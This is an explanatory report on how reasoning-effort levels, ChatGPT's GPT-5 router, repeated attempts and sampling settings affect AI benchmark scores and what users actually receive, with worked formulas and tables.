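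Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the software sends the effort level alongside the prompt, and that the model has learned in training how to behave at each level. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the level affects how long the model reasons, how many files it reads, how much it checks and how far it gets before returning to the user. In one example from the post, which is not an average, the same prompt produces roughly seven times as many tokens at high effort.

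The model still adapts its reasoning to the task. According to OpenAI, its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks at any effort level, and a response may need from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, Claude still reasons about hard problems, but less than at high effort. An easy question may therefore get much the same answer at medium as at max.

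The hard limit is a separate cap on output tokens, including reasoning tokens. A model that reaches the cap while still reasoning returns no visible answer, but the customer still pays for the tokens. OpenAI suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first, while Anthropic suggests a cap of 64,000 for Claude Opus 5 at its two highest effort levels. An evaluator who raises the effort but not the cap could record a lower score at the higher effort level.

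OpenAI also offers a "pro" mode, which does more work on each answer. Programmers can combine it with different effort levels, so "medium effort" doesn't fully describe a run unless the mode is also given.

Level names aren't comparable between models either. Anthropic calibrates the scale separately for each model, according to *Model configuration*, its guide to these settings in Claude Code. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 at medium matched or beat Opus 5 at high on coding and knowledge work. So a new model isn't necessarily worse at its default level than the model it replaces, even if that level is lower.

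Medium is the default reasoning effort for most of OpenAI's current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. Anthropic's defaults vary more, and the same model can have different defaults in the API and in Claude Code.

| Model | Default in Anthropic's API | Default in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | high | xhigh |
| Claude Opus 5 | high | high |
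| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | high | medium |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | medium |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | medium | medium |

Benchmarking Sonnet 5.5 through the API at the default reasoning effort tests it one level above the default for most Claude Code users.

### What the extra effort buys

Cost can rise quickly with reasoning effort, as it does for Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the model on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark whose tasks take it dozens of turns, and reported the time and number of turns for the three highest effort levels. The costs come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

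| Effort | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | $10.41 | 25.7 | 76 |
| xhigh | $14.26 | 34.3 | 91 |
| max | $17.79 | 36.2 | 103 |

Going from high to max effort raises Opus 5's cost by 71% but its number of turns by only 36%, so each turn costs about a quarter more. Artificial Analysis lists a single set of token prices for the model, so the extra cost comes from extra tokens. Some are probably additional reasoning, and some come from rereading a longer record of earlier steps.

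All three levels ranked above every other model on the benchmark. The Decoder also gives Elo ratings for the two lower levels, apparently on the same benchmark, of 1470 at medium and 1223 at low. If these ratings use the same scale as Chatbot Arena's scores, Opus 5 at medium would win about 80% of direct comparisons with Opus 5 at low. At medium, Opus 5 falls just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at max, which has 1505, so lowering the effort from high to medium is enough to change which company's model comes first. Opus 5's default is high, so an API customer who didn't change the setting would still have had one of the top three configurations.

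Effort made much less difference to GPT-5.6 Sol on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks across 55 fields. OpenAI reports a best score of 53.6, which is 13.1 points above Claude Fable 5. At medium effort, the default, Sol scored only 1.7 points lower. It still led Fable by 11.4 points, at roughly a quarter of Fable's estimated cost.

The 40-point gain that *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* found on competition mathematics is at the other extreme. Effort probably matters most when a problem is within the model's ability but takes many steps, and least when the model either solves it quickly or can't solve it at all. Scores also typically level off as models spend longer thinking, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

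Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5.2 is consistent with this. It says that high, the default, already gives most of the gain in capability, and that max often adds only a little over xhigh. It recommends keeping max "for measuring the model's ceiling" and for rare tasks where time and tokens don't matter. On this advice, max is mainly an evaluation setting, so a score at max is a good estimate of what Fable 5.2 can do but a poor guide to what customers who follow the documentation will get.

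Higher reasoning effort can sometimes cost less. In ARC Prize's own software, GPT-6 Astra's run of ARC-AGI-3 at max effort cost about half as much as its run at medium, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This is probably because a model that plans better needs fewer moves to finish a game.

### When more effort does not help

*Inverse scaling* in test-time compute means that a model's score falls as it does more computation. Anthropic treats this as a real risk. In its Claude Code guide, it warns that the max effort level "is prone to overthinking" and advises users to test it before adopting it widely. In its post on effort levels, it says it watches for overthinking during training because it makes the model less effective. Neither page gives figures for how often this happens or how much it lowers scores.

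More reasoning effort has lowered scores in some tests, but the measured cases are scattered. The dips in the DeepSeek coding tests are one example. In another, again run in ARC Prize's own software, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% on ARC-AGI-3 with no reasoning and 17.5% at low effort. (OpenAI's API now rejects requests to run Astra without reasoning, so customers can't reproduce the 35.2% result.) Above low, Astra's scores rose with every level. These results don't show that long reasoning is generally harmful.

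Some low scores at high effort come from the test's limits, as with o3's timeouts on ARC-AGI-1 and perhaps GPT-5.6 Sol's cap of 300 turns. A model at high effort takes longer and uses more turns, so it is more likely to hit these limits even if its reasoning is no worse. To tell whether a limit or worse reasoning lowered a score, an evaluator has to record whether each run ended because the model finished or because it ran out of time, turns or tokens.

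Higher effort can also be worse for the user. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, the models checked more of their work at higher effort levels but also made more choices on their own. At lower levels they returned a first version sooner, which suits a person who wants to review each result and steer the next step. Most benchmarks score only the finished work, so medium effort may be a sensible choice for that person even where max scores higher.

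### The Claude Code default

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company lowered the default effort in Claude Code for models that people were already using. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026 with high as the default. Some users complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and that it used too many tokens. On 4 March, Anthropic changed the default to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Its internal tests had found "slightly lower intelligence" at medium and much shorter waits on most tasks.

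Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. In response, Anthropic made the setting more visible with startup notices and a selector in the interface, but most users kept the medium default. On 7 April the company restored the higher default and called the earlier switch to medium "the wrong tradeoff".

The change did not affect the API, so an outside evaluator who ran Opus 4.6 there in February and again in March would have found no difference, even though the typical Claude Code user had moved to a lower effort level.

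It is hard to say how much of the dissatisfaction was due to reasoning effort. From 26 March to 10 April, Claude Code also had a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A third problem Anthropic found, a system prompt instruction to write less, began only on 16 April.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who found Claude Code "extremely sloppy" over two weeks. He had set the effort to max, so the default can't explain his experience, though the bug might. Nolan also describes a widely shared analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD, which found that Claude had begun to read fewer files before editing code, as it should at lower effort. But in that analysis the shift runs from late February into early March, so it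 may have begun before the default changed. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that Laurenzo had probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had stopped showing users the model's full reasoning.

Anthropic has not published the size of the "slightly lower" result. A small average drop could still lead to strong complaints if the internal tests contained many easy tasks, on which medium and high effort perform similarly, and the users who complained had unusually hard ones. Anthropic also admits that its evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems users reported.

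Claude Code users could undo the change by selecting a higher level, but Nolan reported on 14 April that Pro subscribers using Cowork, another Anthropic agent, or the Claude desktop app could not. Cherny said that a pop-up in Claude Code had told users about the new default, though many complained that Anthropic hadn't highlighted it. Nolan also reported that Anthropic was going to test a high default for Teams and Enterprise customers, even though the article came out a week after the date Anthropic gives for the reversal. Cherny may have made that remark earlier.

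By December 2026, the Claude app had an effort menu for its current models, according to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*. Administrators of Enterprise accounts can remove levels from the menu. In Claude Code, the newest models again run at medium effort by default. If Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 is right, users who accept the default get results at least as good as they did with Opus 5. They are still running Opus 5.5 below the effort level that produces its best results.

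### Thinking time in ChatGPT

OpenAI made a similar change to ChatGPT in September 2025, when it let people who selected GPT-5 Thinking choose how long the model thinks. Plus subscribers could choose Standard or Extended, and subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan could also choose Light or Heavy. Standard replaced Extended as the default for Plus, so subscribers who didn't change the setting got less reasoning than before. TechRadar's *You can now toggle GPT-5’s thinking time for faster or smarter answers* reports that OpenAI said it made the change because some users found the answers too slow.

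TechBriefly's *OpenAI rolls out toggle for GPT-5 thinking effort levels* (2025) lists the four settings' internal "juice" values as 5 for Light, 18 for Standard, 64 for Extended and 200 for Heavy. ITdaily's *OpenAI Gives Users more Control over GPT-5-Thinking Model* gives the same values and cites the news site BleepingComputer as its source, so the two reports may share one origin. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests new tools for effort control and conversation branching* gives a value of 48 for Extended in an earlier test version.

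If the values are right, the default for Plus fell from 64 to 18. The model didn't necessarily use 3.6 times fewer tokens, because the reports don't explain the unit and the model adapts to each question. OpenAI's own help pages describe the settings only in words.

OpenAI reduced thinking time again in early 2026, this time without changing the labels. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company lowered the Standard and Light settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking on 10 January because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The same update lowered Extended by mistake, and people who chose that setting got less thinking time than intended for 25 days, until OpenAI restored it on 4 February. OpenAI also made another small cut to Standard on 3 February. The notes report all of these changes in a single entry dated 4 February and don't say how large any of them was.

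OpenAI says it periodically adjusts thinking times in ChatGPT, so a result from the app needs a date as well as a thinking level. A December test of "GPT-5.2 Thinking, Extended" would not have described the product in late January, even though the model and setting had the same names.

Access to the higher levels depends on the plan and sometimes on the device. When GPT-5.5 was the current model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* said the thinking-time control existed only on the website and a choice made there did not carry over to the phone app. In late October 2026, as GPT-6 was reaching ChatGPT, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* listed the levels as Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. Plus subscribers could choose levels up to High. Free users and subscribers to Go, the cheapest paid plan, could not choose a level above Instant, but they had a "Think" option that ran a smaller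 model.

Reasoning effort can also drop without the user choosing it. Subscribers to the $200 Pro plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro continue with GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium effort.

OpenAI's API and app use different names for reasoning effort levels, which makes it difficult to match a published score to a level in the app. In *Which API thinking_effort levels map to GPT-5.2 Pro*, a user of OpenAI's developer forum asked which API levels correspond to the app's Standard and Extended settings, and suggested either medium and high or high and xhigh. The thread closed without an answer.

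### What the companies disclose about use

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish their default reasoning effort and the levels they offer, but they have disclosed little about what people choose. Anthropic said that most Claude Code users kept reasoning effort at medium in March 2026, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT users seemed to prefer faster answers. Neither gave figures. Anthropic's statement covers about a month in one product, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it measured the preference.

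Neither company appears to publish the share of users or requests at each effort level, for its apps or API. The share of users could differ greatly from the share of requests, because a minority of heavy users may raise the effort and send many of the requests. It would also help to know which tasks people raise it for. If they raise it mainly for hard problems, the default affects important work less than a count of users would suggest.

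The default is still the best guess at what a typical subscriber runs. Anthropic advises people to keep it for most tasks, and Claude Code normally applies max only to the current session, so a user who always wants max has to select it again each session. The default is a weaker guess for API customers, who write their own requests and may have tested several levels before choosing one.

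## Which model did ChatGPT users get after GPT-5's automatic router?

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, ChatGPT's default became a router that chose which model would answer. Two people who selected "GPT-5" could get answers from different models. OpenAI has since removed automatic switching from its consumer plans, except for safety, and users now choose how much the model reasons.

### How the router worked

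OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a fast model that answered most questions, a reasoning model called GPT-5 Thinking for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. Its choice depended on the type of conversation, how complex the request was, whether the request needed tools, and any explicit instruction such as "think hard about this".

OpenAI kept training the router after launch. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the training signals included when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct. These signals can conflict, because a user may prefer a quick answer to a slower and more accurate one, so the router won't necessarily choose the model most likely to be right. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* notes that OpenAI did not disclose the router's architecture.

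Both models had a smaller "mini" version that took over when a user reached a usage limit, so four models could answer under one name. From the start, paid subscribers could avoid the router by selecting GPT-5 Thinking, and subscribers to the Pro and Team plans could also select a version with longer reasoning.

In the API, unlike in ChatGPT, the name "gpt-5" always referred to the reasoning model. Programmers who wanted ChatGPT's fast model had to request "gpt-5-chat-latest". Setting "gpt-5" to minimal reasoning effort did not reproduce the fast model, because the two were different models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). An evaluator who ran "gpt-5" through the API was therefore testing a model that ChatGPT used for only some messages.

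### Scores with and without reasoning

The launch scores in the developer announcement are for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, one level above the API's default. The announcement's tables don't include "gpt-5-chat-latest", and the closest substitute in them is GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model that answers without reasoning first.

| Benchmark | GPT-5, high effort | GPT-5 mini, high effort | GPT-4.1, no reasoning |
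|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 94.6% | 91.1% | 46.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 85.7% | 82.3% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 74.9% | 71.0% | 54.6% |
| BrowseComp Long Context, up to 128,000 tokens (answering from search results) | 90.0% | 89.4% | 85.9% |

GPT-4.1 is an imperfect substitute for the fast GPT-5 model, which could have scored higher or lower. The gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 reflects other improvements between the two generations as well as the effect of reasoning. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* described the non-reasoning model as much less of an advance than the reasoning one, which makes the substitution more plausible.

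If these figures are a fair guide, going without reasoning mattered much more than getting a smaller model. On software repair, GPT-5 mini scored about 4 points below GPT-5, while GPT-4.1 scored about 20 points below it. A subscriber who used up the allowance for GPT-5 Thinking and continued with its mini version probably lost less than one whose hard question went to the fast model. The choice of model made little difference to answers based on search results.

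### The failure at launch

Users quickly complained that GPT-5 made simple mistakes. The day after the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the autoswitcher broke" for part of the day and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. Some questions that should have gone to the reasoning model had not reached it. He promised to adjust how the router chose between the two models and to make it clearer which one had answered.

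The outage explains only some of the complaints. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that people also missed older models and disliked having so little control. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told her that the router might be sending parts of one query to different models, which could produce contradictory answers, but he could not confirm this.

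On 12 August, OpenAI let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking, and restored GPT-4o for paid subscribers. Auto kept the router. Altman expected most users to want Auto, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

The same update let Plus subscribers send 3,000 messages a week to GPT-5 Thinking before ChatGPT switched them to the mini version, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Few people would send that many, so a Plus subscriber who always wanted reasoning could now get it by changing one setting.

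### How many people used reasoning?

Within three days of GPT-5's launch, Altman said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24% (Willison, 2025). Willison concluded from the figures that few people had used the old model menu to move up from GPT-4o.

Altman's figures don't separate users the router sent to a reasoning model from users who selected one. Plus subscribers could already select reasoning models before GPT-5, and some may have tried GPT-5 Thinking because it was new. The figures also cover only the first few days, including the outage.

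Altman's percentages are also shares of users, not messages, so his 7% for free users is compatible with very different shares of messages. Suppose 100 free users send ten messages each on the same day, and seven of them use reasoning. If each of the seven gets reasoning on just one message, it applies to seven of 1,000 messages, or 0.7%. If they get it on every message, the share is 7%. If they also send 50 messages each instead of ten, the share is 350 of 1,280, or about 27%.

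### From a launch score to an expected score

If q is the share of queries that get reasoning, the score to expect from the whole system is

expected score = q × reasoning score + (1 − q) × non-reasoning score

The table applies this formula to two of the benchmarks, again with GPT-4.1 in place of the fast model. The rows for 1%, 7% and 24% show what the scores would be if the shares of users that Altman gave were also the shares of queries.

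| Share of queries that get reasoning (q) | SWE-bench Verified | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54.6% | 46.4% |
| 1% | 54.8% | 46.9% |
| 7% | 56.0% | 49.8% |
| 24% | 59.5% | 58.0% |
| 50% | 64.8% | 70.5% |
| 100% | 74.9% | 94.6% |

At 7%, the expected score on software repair is almost 19 points below the launch score of 74.9%, and at 24% it is about 15 points below. Even GPT-5 Thinking may have scored lower than 74.9% in ChatGPT, since the launch scores used high effort and the app may have given the model less time.

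The formula assumes that the queries that get reasoning are no harder or easier than the rest, but a router is designed to pick the queries that need reasoning. In an invented set of 100 questions, both models answer 60 correctly, only the reasoning model answers another 20 correctly, and neither answers the last 20 correctly. The reasoning model scores 80% and the fast model 60%. If the router sends a random 20 questions to the reasoning model, the expected score is 64%. If it sends exactly the 20 that need reasoning, the score is 80%, the same as if the reasoning model had answered every question. If it sends 20 that the fast model would have answered correctly anyway, the score stays at 60%.

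A more general version of the formula is

expected score = non-reasoning score + q × average gain on the queries that get reasoning

The average gain equals the difference between the two models' scores if routing is random, and is larger if routing is good. OpenAI has not published the average gain for GPT-5's router, so the scores in the table could be too low.

The value of q also depends on the kind of question. The router presumably sent competition mathematics problems to the reasoning model more often than requests for a birthday message, so even an exact figure for all ChatGPT messages would not give the right q for AIME. To measure the app's performance on AIME, an evaluator would have to enter the problems in the app with Auto selected, and repeat the test as OpenAI retrained the router.

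### The end of automatic switching for free users

On 11 December 2025, when it released GPT-5.2, OpenAI stopped automatically switching Free and Go users to the reasoning model. They got the fast model, now called GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected Thinking from the tools menu. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

OpenAI's release note says the change was meant "to maximize choice". This seems unlikely to be the main reason, since the note also says free users could "still" choose Thinking, which suggests they already had that option.

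The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports a more convincing explanation from WIRED. A source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced daily active users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI told WIRED that feedback showed Free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back for them once the technology improved.

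Reasoning also costs OpenAI more. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* describes this as an important motive and predicts that many free users will never check which model they have. The two explanations could both be true, since slow answers and higher costs would each have given OpenAI a reason to make the change.

If free users went back to their old habits and q fell from 7% to 1%, the expected score on software repair would fall by only 1.2 points. As with the lower default in Claude Code, the loss on hard questions could be larger than the average. Free users may also have still received some reasoning. OpenAI had said in November that GPT-5.1 Instant used "light adaptive reasoning" on tougher questions, and GPT-5.2 Instant may have done the same.

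The December change probably mattered less for conversations with signs of distress than both news reports suggest. They say it removed a safety feature, because the router had been sending these conversations to reasoning models. But OpenAI had already begun sending them to an updated GPT-5 Instant on 3 October, which it said now handled them as well as the reasoning models did.

### The case for a router

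The best argument for the router is that it gave reasoning to people who would never have selected it. Before GPT-5, fewer than 1% of free users used a reasoning model on a given day. The Decoder points out that most people don't know ChatGPT has models of different ability, and those who do often can't tell which one suits their question. Even if far less than 7% of free users' queries went to reasoning models under the router, that was probably still well above the share when users had to choose a model themselves.

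Routing can also save time and money. In the example with 100 questions, a perfect router gets the full benefit of reasoning while using it on only a fifth of them. Robert Nishihara, a co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, told Goldman that a system of several models also lets a company upgrade one part without disturbing the rest.

In practice, routers make mistakes that users can't easily see. Anand Chowdhary, co-founder of the sales software company FirstQuadrant, told Goldman, "When it whiffs, it feels broken." A router can estimate how hard a question is from its text, but often not how much harm a wrong answer would do. Someone checking a medicine dose may want more reasoning than the question seems to need.

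OpenAI pays for the reasoning and loses users when answers are slow, so it has reasons to make the router set a high threshold for using reasoning. A visible control is better for users who can judge whether their questions need reasoning. An imperfect router was probably better than a default without reasoning for users who never open the menu, provided they were willing to wait.

### What each plan gets now

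Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching until September 2026, but OpenAI gradually made it less prominent. In March, it moved Auto into a configuration menu, as an option that let ChatGPT switch from Instant to Thinking. In June, it renamed the reasoning levels, and users could then allow ChatGPT to switch from Instant to Medium.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reports that in August one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took over both quick replies and longer reasoning for these subscribers. OpenAI had planned to combine the two in a single model since the GPT-5 system card. Because the same model could now answer at every level, subscribers choosing a level were no longer choosing between a fast model and a reasoning model.

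OpenAI retired automatic switching for Plus and Pro on 14 September, except for safety purposes. After that, according to an OpenAI help page, asking ChatGPT to "think harder" would not change the thinking level on these plans. In August 2025, the router had used this request as one of its signals.

On 7 October 2026, OpenAI began making GPT-6 Sol the default for paid plans in ChatGPT's Chat tab, which is for ordinary conversations. The table lists each plan's default in that tab, based on OpenAI's release notes and latest help page.

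| Plan | Default model | How a user gets more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | GPT-6 Luna or GPT-5.6 Luna | By selecting Think |
| Plus | GPT-6 Sol | By choosing Medium or High |
| Pro | GPT-6 Sol | By choosing Medium, High, Extra High or Pro |
| Business | GPT-6 Sol | By choosing a level up to Pro, or automatically if the "Higher intelligence" setting is on |
| Enterprise | GPT-6 Sol, if administrators allow it | By choosing a level up to Pro, subject to the workspace's settings |

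OpenAI's pages list different models for Free and Go users. According to the October release note, these users get GPT-6 Luna. The help page still lists GPT-5.6 Luna, although OpenAI has updated the page since releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The rollout may be incomplete, or OpenAI may have overlooked that part of the page. The help page also lists GPT-5.6 Luna as the smaller model behind Think.

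For paid plans, the default model is clearer than the default amount of reasoning. The help page says that people who had selected the latest model keep their previous thinking level when they move to GPT-6, but it doesn't give the starting level for new subscribers.

A score for OpenAI's best-known model applies to few of these defaults. In the Chat tab, users get GPT-6 Astra only if they are on an eligible plan and select the Pro level. Plus subscribers can use Astra in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, but their ordinary chats run on GPT-6 Sol. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are available in Work and Codex but have not replaced the models in the Chat tab.

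## How do repeated attempts and sampling settings change a score?

Because the software draws each token at random, an evaluator can raise a model's score by letting it try each task several times. Whether users can get the same benefit depends on how the evaluator picks among the attempts.

### Temperature

A model gives every possible next token i a number z_i, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities:

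probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become about 94% and 6%, and at T = 2 they become 67% and 33%. At temperature 0 the software simply takes the most likely token.

A low temperature makes a model's attempts more alike. That suits a user who wants consistent answers, but repeating a task doesn't help much if the model makes the same mistake every time. The best temperature for a single attempt may therefore be too low for a test that allows many.

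### Ways to count several attempts

| Method | What counts as success | Can a user do this without knowing the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | The only attempt is right | Yes |
| Majority voting | The most common answer is right | Yes, if the answers are short enough to compare |
| Best of several | The answer that a scoring model rates highest is right | Yes, with a suitable scoring model |
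| pass@k | At least one of k attempts is right | Only with a way to check each attempt, such as a set of tests |
| pass^k | All k attempts are right | Not applicable, because there is nothing to choose |

With pass@k, the evaluator uses the answer key to find a success among the attempts. If every attempt at every task has the same probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. This gives

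pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass^k = p^k. Snorkel AI (2026) uses all three measures for k = 3 in its Senior SWE-Bench coding benchmark, where Claude Opus 5 passes the behavioural tests on 62.1% of tasks in a single trial. By these formulas, its pass@3 would be 94.6% and its pass^3 would be 23.9%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which brings both figures closer to 62.1%.

### The tasks a model never solves

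The formula is far off for SRE-Bench, the reverse-engineering benchmark in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. According to a later version of the announcement, the benchmark's tasks use software that was written from scratch and whose source code was not published, so a model can't succeed by remembering the code.

| Model | One attempt | Within four attempts, by the formula | Within four attempts, as OpenAI reports |
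|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 96.2% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.98% | 99.2% |

The formula overestimates the score because it treats every task as equally difficult. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half scores 50% however many attempts it gets, but the formula gives 94% for four attempts.

The simplest way to fit Sol's two scores is to assume that it never solves some tasks and is equally likely to solve each of the others. The scores then imply that Sol never solves about 31% of the tasks and solves the rest about 81% of the time. For Astra, the same calculation gives under 1% and about 89%. On this assumption, Astra's improvement came mostly from solving tasks that Sol could not, with a small gain on tasks that Sol could already solve.

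But four attempts are too few to tell an impossible task from one that the model very rarely solves. Sol's scores fit just as well if it has a 1% chance of solving slightly under a third of the tasks on each attempt and an 82% chance of solving the others. It would then reach about 88% within 100 attempts, instead of staying at 69% as it would if those harder tasks were impossible. The difference hardly matters to someone who will give up after two tries, but it matters a lot for a claim about harm, because an attacker may be able to run an exploit hundreds of times and see whether it works.

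### Voting and scoring models

Majority voting helps when the right answer is the model's most common one. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all different, a vote over 64 attempts will almost always be right. If it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the vote will almost always be wrong, even though some attempts were right.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports three scores for o1, the company's first reasoning model, on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam. o1 scores 74% with one sample per problem, 83% with a vote over 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranks 1,000 samples. A programmer could reproduce the vote at 64 times the cost of a single sample, but would need a comparable scoring function to reproduce the 93% score.

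Voting helped o1 much less on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, where the score rose only from 77.3% to 78.0%. On the biology questions it fell from 69.2% to 68.4%, but that difference is too small to be meaningful. OpenAI's biology voting scores for three models match 12, 13 and 14 right answers out of 19, so one question is worth more than five points. Voting also adds little when a model's score is already close to 100%. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports that o4-mini with a Python tool scored 99.5% on AIME 2025 in one attempt and 100% with a vote over eight attempts.

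Voting is less useful for computer programs because two correct programs may look quite different. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many more programs than it could submit and chose among them using the contest's public tests, tests the model had written and a learned scoring function. It got 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for submissions chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it got 362 points, above the gold medal threshold. That higher score relied on the contest's grader to identify the good programs, which few users could arrange for their own problems.

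### The dispute over Grok 3

In February 2025, xAI announced its Grok 3 models and compared them with OpenAI's o3-mini. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports that Grok 3 scored 93.3% on AIME 2025 at "our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". "Cons@64" means a majority vote over 64 attempts. The other figures below come from Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*.

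| Model | Vote over 64 attempts | One attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 93.3% | 77.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 90.8% | 82% |
| o3-mini, high effort | No figure | 86.6% |

An OpenAI employee objected that xAI was comparing its own models' scores from a vote over 64 attempts with o3-mini's score from a single attempt. With one attempt each, o3-mini leads Grok 3 by 9.3 points instead of trailing it by 6.7. Grok 3 mini also beats Grok 3 on single attempts but loses to it on the 64-attempt vote.

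Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, replied that the company was following OpenAI's practice. He was partly right, because OpenAI's charts for o1 had also shown a 64-sample vote as a shaded extension of each bar. But OpenAI also gave voting scores for the older GPT-4o, so readers could compare the models on equal terms. Data Phoenix points out that OpenAI had also compared o1's voting score with o3-mini's single-attempt score, where the extra attempts favoured the older model.

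The single-attempt score was probably the better guide for users. xAI told people to press a Think button to use Grok 3's reasoning, without suggesting that the button ran 64 attempts. The API was weeks away, so anyone reproducing the vote would have had to ask the same question 64 times by hand.

### Parallel attempts as a test and as a product

Anthropic has published coding scores with *parallel test-time compute*, which means running several attempts at once and submitting one. According to R&D World, Claude Sonnet 4 scored up to 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified this way. The later Claude Opus 4.1 scored nearly 75% in the standard configuration. Comparing the two scores without accounting for the different settings would make the older Sonnet look like the better programmer.

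Anthropic's score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 77.2% to 82.0% with parallel compute, according to Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5*. Verdent, which sells a coding agent, ran the same model on all 500 tasks and got 76.1% in one attempt and 81.2% within three. If the model had a 76.1% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would solve 98.6% within three, so this benchmark also has many tasks that the model rarely or never solves.

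Both gains are about five points, although Verdent's pass@3 uses the benchmark's own tests to find the successful attempt. This suggests that a good way of choosing among attempts can capture much of the benefit of repeated attempts in coding. The evidence is limited, since the two companies used different agents and Anthropic may have run more than three attempts. A programmer can do something similar by running an agent several times and discarding the changes that break existing tests, but has to pay for every run.

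Some products make several attempts at a problem for the user. xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, released in July 2025, uses several AI agents on one problem. Scientific American reports that it scored 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, compared with 38.6% for Grok 4 with tools. Only Heavy subscribers could use the version with the higher score, so the lower score is the right comparison for everyone else.

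OpenAI sells a version called GPT-6 Astra Pro on its Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, but not on Plus. OpenAI does not say in its launch announcement whether this version runs attempts in parallel.

### How large a difference is noise?

Scores on small benchmarks vary most from run to run. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the software's random draws. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, so each one is worth more than three points.

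The paper describes the variation as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the lowest and highest runs, because independent draws on 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points. A gap of 15 points over 20 runs would imply a standard deviation of about 4 points.

*The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) repeated each test eight times, and its results agree with this. The standard deviations were below 5 points on AIME, below 2 on GPQA and below 0.5 on all its other benchmarks. In *LongReasonArena* (2025), one model's scores over eight seeds ranged from 47.8 to 50.6, with a standard deviation of 0.86.

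These figures give a rough test for comparing two models. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of one run, so a difference of up to about 2.8 (1.96 × √2) single-run standard deviations is consistent with chance at the usual 95% level. Averaging m runs of each model divides this threshold by √m. The table uses the upper limits from *The Tell-Tale Norm*, so the true thresholds may be lower.

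| Benchmark | Standard deviation of one run | Threshold with one run per model | Threshold with eight runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 5 points | 14 points | 5 points |
| GPQA | 2 points | 5.5 points | 2 points |
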